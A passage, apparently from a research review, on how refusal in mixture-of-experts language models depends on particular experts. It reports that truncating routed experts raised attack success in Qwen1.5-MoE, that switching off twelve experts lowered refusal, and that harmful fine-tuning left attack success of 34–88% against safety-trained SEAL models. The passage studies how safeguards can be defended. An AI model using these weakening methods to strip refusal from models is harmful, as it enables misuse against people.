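Models differ in how much their refusal depends on a few experts. Truncation removes the experts with the smallest gate weights among those selected. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this raised ASR even when the researchers restored the total weight, so the lower-ranked experts must contribute to refusal on at least some requests.

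The results for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite could fit whether refusal depends on a few important experts or many minor ones, because lower gate weights would weaken both. Qwen3-30B-A3B became slightly safer with two fewer experts per token, even though *SAFEX* lowered its refusal rate by switching off twelve particular experts. These results can both be true if those twelve usually rank high enough to still be selected when each token uses two fewer experts.

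There is little evidence on whether expert-restricted training makes refusal more durable. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned their SEAL models on harmful examples, and the attack success rate afterwards was still 34% to 88%. An earlier version of *RASA* (2026) limits its threat model to what a user can do through prompts, which excludes later changes to the model. The MESA version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite kept refusing when the routed experts' weight was halved, a much larger cut than in the example above. That is the closest test so far to serving with fewer experts, but it did not change the number of experts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested only released models, not ones trained with RASA, MESA or SEAL.

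Their results suggest one advantage for SEAL. Truncation removes only routed experts, so a shared expert keeps its full weight, along with any refusal trained into it. But a very wide shared expert did not protect refusal in Qwen1.5-MoE, which had the largest rise in ASR. Its developers had not trained that expert specifically to refuse.
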